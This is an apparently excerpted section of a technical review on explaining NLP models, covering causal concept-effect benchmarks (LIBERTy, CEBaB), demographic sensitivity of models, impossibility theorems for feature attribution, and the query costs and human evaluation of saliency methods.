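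Their error measure is the average of the three CEBaB distances. They also score order-faithfulness on individual texts, which is the fraction of classes for which the explanation gives the correct order of two concept changes by how much they raise the class's probability. Suppose more education changes an applicant's probabilities of being weak, qualified and outstanding by (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3), and a change of age changes them by (−0.1, 0, 0.1). The difference is (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2). If the estimated difference is (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2), two of the three signs agree and the score is 0.67, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

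| Method | Order-faithfulness | Error | Nurses | Disease | Applicants | DeBERTa | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching, concept probabilities | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Approx | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching, sentence embeddings | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
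| Matching, pre-trained DeBERTa | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Edits by Gemini | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LEACE | 0.46 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – | 0.62 | – |

The last five columns show the error for each dataset and for two of the explained models. LEACE has results only for the disease data, where removing a symptom makes sense, and only for the three fine-tuned models.

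The order of the methods reverses what Gat and colleagues found on CEBaB, where edits had the lowest errors. Here every kind of matching beat edits overall. The best method compares texts using a DeBERTa model that Toker and colleagues fine-tuned to predict the same outcome as the explained models. Its error for DeBERTa was only 0.16, probably because the matcher and the explained model were nearly the same network. For GPT-4o its error was 0.48, not far below the 0.58 for edits. It is unclear why this matching works so well. Training a network to predict an outcome tends to place texts with similar outcomes close together, so I would expect the nearest match to understate the effect of a concept that changes the outcome.

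For rankings over a whole dataset, matching with fine-tuned DeBERTa again had the best average order-faithfulness on all three datasets, from 0.78 to 0.88. But for GPT-4o, edits tied with the best matching method on the nurse interviews (both 0.95) and beat it on the job applications (0.75 against 0.64). ConceptSHAP averaged between 0.33 and 0.45, so a random ranking would have done better.

### Why did edits do badly?

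Toker and colleagues think that CEBaB measures how well a method imitates human editing. CEBaB's workers changed as little of each review as they could, and language models edit in much the same way. But a LIBERTy counterfactual follows the equations, so an editor without access to them will change the wrong things. Gat and colleagues' best editor on CEBaB was a small T5 model trained on CEBaB's own human edits, which fits this account.

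The rest of the evidence fits less well with the idea that edits fail because the editor misjudges the mediators. If so, edits should do worst where there are the most mediators, but they did worst on the disease data, where five of the seven symptoms affect no other symptom and so have no mediators. Approx also beat the edits, although it largely ignores mediators because it keeps all the other concepts the same (or allows one mismatch when there is no exact match).

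A comparison of prompts points the same way. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the job applications, with the three fine-tuned models:

| Prompt | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Change only this concept | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| "Fix all" | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Keep the confounders fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Keep the confounders fixed, let the mediators change | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The paper says the last prompt worked best and uses it in all its other experiments, but "fix all" did slightly better on both measures. The paper describes "fix all" as keeping every other concept the same, but the prompt printed in its appendix says that some concepts may need adjusting. This therefore isn't a clean test of mediators either. The table does suggest that more causal detail in the prompt made little difference.

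GPT-4o's rewriting of the texts may be a better explanation. It writes each counterfactual from scratch, so details unrelated to the equations also change. In one printed example, an applicant's socioeconomic background goes from low to medium, and the new statement adds that she has led teams. A model that screens applicants may well respond to that addition. The benchmark counts this response as part of the effect of socioeconomic status, because GPT-4o's writing is part of the causal model. An editor that changed only the sentence about her background would score worse because it left her work history unchanged.

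Small edits may also score lower because of ties. For Llama-3.1 on the disease data, the edits had an order-faithfulness of 0.10, much worse than guessing. If two edits leave the model's output unchanged, the difference between their effects is zero, so its sign can't match that of a nonzero difference in the reference. Matching averages three texts that differ from the original in many ways, so exact ties should be rarer.

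The synthetic texts give matching another advantage. GPT-4o wrote both the candidate matches and the counterfactuals, while Gemini wrote the edits, so the matches are closer to the counterfactuals in style. This could favour matching even if both methods handled the concepts equally well. On CEBaB, where people wrote the counterfactuals, the fluent edits came closer to them.

GPT-4o is also one of the explained models, and it might respond differently to its own writing than to Gemini's, but the results show no consistent sign of this. For GPT-4o, the edits had an error of 0.79 on the disease data, worse than every kind of matching, and 0.43 on the job applications, better than every kind. Repeating the benchmark with a different writer, and with GPT-4o as the editor, would separate the effect of shared style from that of causal knowledge. Without that test, LIBERTy shows that edits work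 well on CEBaB but not on every kind of text, but it doesn't show that language models fail because they misunderstand causes.

### How much do models respond to race, gender and age?

LIBERTy's counterfactuals can also measure how strongly the explained models respond to a concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in a model's class probabilities when a concept changes, then average over texts. A score of 0 means the probabilities don't change, and the maximum of 2 means the model moves all its probability from one class to another. The last column gives the effect built into the equations.

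| Concept | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses: race | 0.350 | 0.421 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Nurses: gender | 1.192 | 0.743 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Nurses: age | 0.758 | 0.512 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| Applicants: race | 0.715 | 0.742 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| Applicants: gender | 0.432 | 0.398 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
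| Applicants: age | 0.613 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.913 |

Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o responded less than the fine-tuned models in most rows. Toker and colleagues believe this is because of deliberate choices developers made in post-training. The clear exception is race in the nurse interviews, where GPT-4o's score was the highest of any model and exceeded the effect in the equations.

A simpler possible explanation for the low scores is that Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, unlike the other three models, were not trained on the data in which gender and age predicted the outcome, so they did not learn the invented effects. The low scores were also not limited to demographic concepts. In the nurse interviews, Llama-3.1 scored between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts, including the nurse's department and seniority. Scores this similar may reflect the incidental changes that come with every rewrite.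 GPT-4o responded less to an applicant's certificates (0.227) and volunteering (0.251) than to race. Comparing each model with a version from before post-training would test more directly whether post-training lowered the scores.

A mediator may explain the exception. These scores measure total effects, and in LIBERTy's equations a nurse's race and gender influence which department the nurse works in, while age does not. GPT-4o's predictions depended very strongly on department (1.203), which is a sensible basis for judging the risk of violence. This could account for its high scores for race and gender and its low score for age, even if neither race nor gender directly affected its predictions. Changing a nurse's race while keeping the department and other mediators fixed would give the direct effect, which is more relevant to whether the model discriminates. Both models date from 2024,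 so these figures may not hold for newer ones.

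## Comparison with saliency scores

### What each explanation can express

In an additive explanation, a word contributes the same amount whatever the other words are. A single number therefore can't describe the effect of "not", which lowers the score of "good" and raises the score of "bad". Better sampling doesn't solve this problem. A saliency score can still be correct for one sentence. For example, leave-one-out correctly measures the effect of deleting "not" from "not bad", but that score doesn't carry over to a text without "bad".

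Decision trees, interaction lists and phrase hierarchies can all show such reversals, but they make the explanation longer. Ten words have ten saliency scores but 1,023 possible groups, so an explanation has to leave out most groups.

Concept effects measure something different from saliency scores. In a review that praises the food in several ways, deleting any one word may barely change the predicted rating, even if the model would have predicted two fewer stars had the review said the food was bad. Conversely, the two-star effect doesn't show which words the model responded to.

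### The impossibility theorems

People often treat a saliency score as a prediction. They take a positive score to mean that more of the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero to mean that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither inference is safe for a class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. The methods in this class have two properties:

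- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with part of the baseline outside the range of interest. It further assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

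A model with one feature is enough to show the proof. Let the input be $x = 2$ and the baseline 0, and suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with $x$ between 1.5 and 2.5. Here are three possible models, with straight lines between the points:

| Model | x = 0 | x = 1.5 | x = 2 | x = 2.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
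| C | −7 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 7 |

With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal $f(2) - f(0)$. A and B get the same score although one rises and the other falls. A and C behave identically near 2 but get different scores because they differ at the baseline. For a model with many features, the proof sums functions like these, and linearity ensures that each feature keeps its score.

A user who sees a score of 0 and answers "rising" with probability $q$ is right about A with probability $q$ and about B with probability $1 - q$. The two always add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. The theorem states this for every test that relies only on the score:

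$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Both quantities describe the worst case over all possible models, so the scores might still work on the models people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether the scores revealed if the output was sensitive to a feature at all, and the direction of the feature's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME, which lack completeness, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

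None of these experiments used text, and the theorem as it stands does not cover word masks, because a word is either present or absent and has no nearby values. If the model simply adds up word effects, a complete and linear score equals the effect of deleting the word. When words interact, the score no longer determines that effect. As noted earlier, "not bad" could have the same Shapley values in a model without interactions as in the toy model. Deleting "bad" lowers the toy model's output by 1.2 but would raise the other model's output by 0.4, so the Shapley value does not reveal even the direction of the effect.

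Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation narrows down a model's possible behaviour on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. For tabular data, they prove that SHAP does not if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share a feature value with the explained input. Two deep trees can differ in those outputs and still make the same predictions on any given finite sample. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth.

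They prove a similar result for counterfactuals. An altered input with a different label is evidence only about that input, unless it is the closest such input to the original or the user knows that the model is simple. If the user generalizes from an edited review, the same objection therefore applies as to a saliency score.

Günther and colleagues leave text to future work. A short text can be masked in only a limited number of ways, so its saliency scores do rule out some of the scores the model could give its masked versions. If we know the model's scores for the full and empty texts, we can work out from the Shapley values for "not bad" that "not" alone scores 1.8 more than "bad" alone, but we can't work out the score of either word.

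### Ways around the theorems

One response is to give up completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, add a third axiom, that a feature with no effect gets a score of zero. They show that for smooth models, any method satisfying all three axioms must resemble gradient times input, with a remainder that depends on how curved the model is. They consider this too restrictive and keep only linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method that is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. This exemption is not evidence that a method works, since the theorem doesn't apply to random scores either.

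Another response is to check whether the model is simple enough for saliency scores. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends training an additive model on the same data and generally trusting SHAP if the additive model easily matches the black box. For a single text, the equivalent check is the $R^2$ of a linear surrogate. The value of 0.45 for "not bad" would be a warning against trusting its scores.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, because single-feature scores fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, which is also the idea behind interaction lists and phrase hierarchies.

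Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model until the answer is clear. For ten continuous features, they calculate that detecting a small effect with over 90% reliability could take roughly 20,000 queries, even if the output can't change abruptly. Questions about words can take far fewer, since one query shows what happens if "bad" is deleted.

### When saliency methods disagree

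*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable.

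Two methods can rank features differently for the same decision and both be correct. For example, adding "bad" to an empty text changes the score by 2, and adding "not" changes it by only 0.2. Deleting "bad" from the full text changes the score by 1.2, and deleting "not" changes it by 3. The two experiments rank the words in opposite orders. This contradicts the claim in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) that a trained model can have only one correct ranking of features for a decision, and that disagreement therefore means at least one method is unfaithful.

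When methods disagree, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes checking whether they explain the same output in the same units, whether they remove features in the same way, and how much of the difference is sampling error. A disagreement counts against a method only if these factors don't explain it.

Equally accurate models can also rank features differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers correlated features that are equally useful. For any model that ranks one of them higher, another model with the same error ranks the other higher. In its simulations, the ranking flipped about half the time, and changing the version of SHAP didn't prevent this. This matters to someone who wants to learn about the data, but an analyst who wants to explain one particular model can still query that model.

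Most comparisons on large language models come from researchers who are proposing a method of their own. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), for example, makes the tests fairer by having every method keep the same expected amount of information, but it also introduces a new method. Two other papers have less at stake:

- *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) adopts an existing form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. On 60 failures by language models, changing the highest-scored tokens fixed every case with two versions of this method and 96.7% with plain gradients. That is a difference of only two cases.
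- *ICE* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate explanations, compares gradients with attention on seven models and six languages. Gradients were more faithful for one model in French (73.4% against 59.6%), while attention was slightly ahead for another in German (82.7% against 80.4%). The choice of method mattered less on long texts, where differences stayed below 2.1 points, compared with 11.8 points on single sentences.

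Gradients, attention and relevance propagation all require the model's weights, so these results give little guidance to someone who can only send queries.

### Queries and access

The table shows roughly what each method needs to explain a 300-word text.

| Method | Queries | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | one forward and one backward pass | weights |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | weights |
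| Concept edits, four concepts | 5 | four rewrites by a language model |
| ContextCite, whole sentences | 32 | token probabilities |
| Leave-one-out | 301 | none |
| LS-Tree | about 600 | probabilities and a parser |
| LIME | 100 to 3,000 | none |
| ProxySPEX | 4,900 to 19,700 | none |
| Sampled Shapley values | about 300 per random word order | none |
| HEDGE | up to 718,000 | probabilities |

The range for LIME covers settings that researchers have used on text. For Shapley values, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) used a sampling size of 1,000 for BERT classifiers. Sampling 1,000 complete word orders for a 300-word text would take about 300,000 queries.

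The figure for HEDGE is an upper limit. HEDGE compares 299 cuts at the first step, 298 at the next and so on, which makes 44,850 comparisons with up to 16 queries each. Reusing earlier results should reduce the total to tens of thousands of queries, and splitting the text into sentences first would reduce it further. At a tenth of a second per query, leave-one-out takes half a minute, ProxySPEX takes 8 to 33 minutes, and HEDGE could take 20 hours without reuse.

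A decision tree for a whole dataset takes many queries to build, but once it exists, explaining another text takes none.

Many commercial services return only a label or a piece of text, without probabilities. This affects leave-one-out most. A review that calls the soup "bland and tasteless" stays negative when only one of those words is deleted, so both get a score of zero. A 300-word review may have no single word whose deletion changes the label. Random masks remove about half the words, so the label changes more often, which still gives LIME and ProxySPEX variation to fit, but each query provides less information than it would with probabilities. LS-Tree fails in its original form because it takes the logarithm of a probability, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

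If the service gives varying answers to the same text, the analyst can estimate a probability by repeating each query. With 100 repeats, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, but leave-one-out takes 30,100 queries. Repeating queries doesn't help if the answers never vary.

Average concept effects lose less information than saliency scores when a model returns only labels. An analyst can edit 1,000 reviews and estimate the percentage of labels that change, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. For generated text, the analyst can compare the new response with the original, as MExGen does.

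### Do explanations help people predict a model?

If an explanation shows how a model works, readers should get better at predicting the model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They used two neural networks, one that classified excerpts from film reviews and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

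Students took two kinds of test. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted its output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one. The model was wrong on half the inputs, so students could not succeed just by judging the reviews correctly themselves.

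Besides LIME, the students tried three other kinds of explanation and a combination of all four. An anchor is a rule such as "if this word is present, the prediction will almost certainly stay the same". A decision-boundary explanation changes the input step by step until the prediction flips. A prototype explanation shows the most similar typical example, and comes from a separate model designed to make predictions using such examples. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

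| Explanation | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Combination | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Before seeing explanations, students' predictions were correct about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on income. No explanation clearly helped with the reviews, although the intervals are wide enough to include a gain of ten points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 ± 8.6 points. Across both groupings, they made 20 comparisons and found two significant effects, where about one would be expected by chance.

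Students gave LIME the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.8 out of 7, although it barely improved their predictions. More generally, their ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people which explanation seems most faithful.

One failure shows why word scores may not be enough. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Students were asked to predict its output for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. For the first sentence, LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 each, with a constant of 0.91. The second sentence replaced three of those words, but removing all three would have lowered LIME's prediction by less than 0.12, and LIME had no scores for the new words. After seeing explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13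 students answered correctly.

Later human studies have not settled the matter. The studies of decision trees and phrase hierarchies described earlier had eight to eleven participants each. *ALMANACS* (2023) is a benchmark that measures how much explanations help predict a language model's answers to yes/no questions. Its test questions differ from its training questions, because a predictor could otherwise succeed by interpolating between known answers. The paper also notes that an "explanation" containing the right answer can help even if it has nothing to do with the model's internals, because the model is often right.

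### Choosing a method

Saliency scores are a sensible place to start because they take little compute, and a list with one score per sentence remains readable for a long document. They can be enough when a few separate words decide the outcome, as with the message headers that the newsgroup classifier relied on. Additive scores can come fairly close even where interactions matter. In the tests by Butler and colleagues, the linear model reached at least 80% of the boosted trees' $R^2$ on average.

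An analyst can check whether word scores are enough for a particular text. Fit a linear function to the model's scores on random masks, test it on new masks, then delete the highest-scored words from the full text and compare the results with the predictions. If the linear function does badly, boosted trees can use the same masks, with more added if necessary. For other questions, a different method is a better starting point:

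| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Would deleting this word change the output? | Delete it and query the model again |
| Which sentences in a document led to this statement? | Random sentence masks with a linear fit, as in ContextCite |
| Which words act together? | ProxySPEX, or SPEX if the words have no separate effects |
| Where in a sentence does the sentiment change? | A phrase hierarchy, with the interaction shown at each split |
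| What rules does the model seem to follow across a dataset? | A decision tree, tested on newly generated texts |
| Which input word affects which output word? | SOCRAT's regression, with random masks in place of its autoencoder |
| What if the food had been bad? | Edited reviews or matched reviews, since each did better on a different benchmark |
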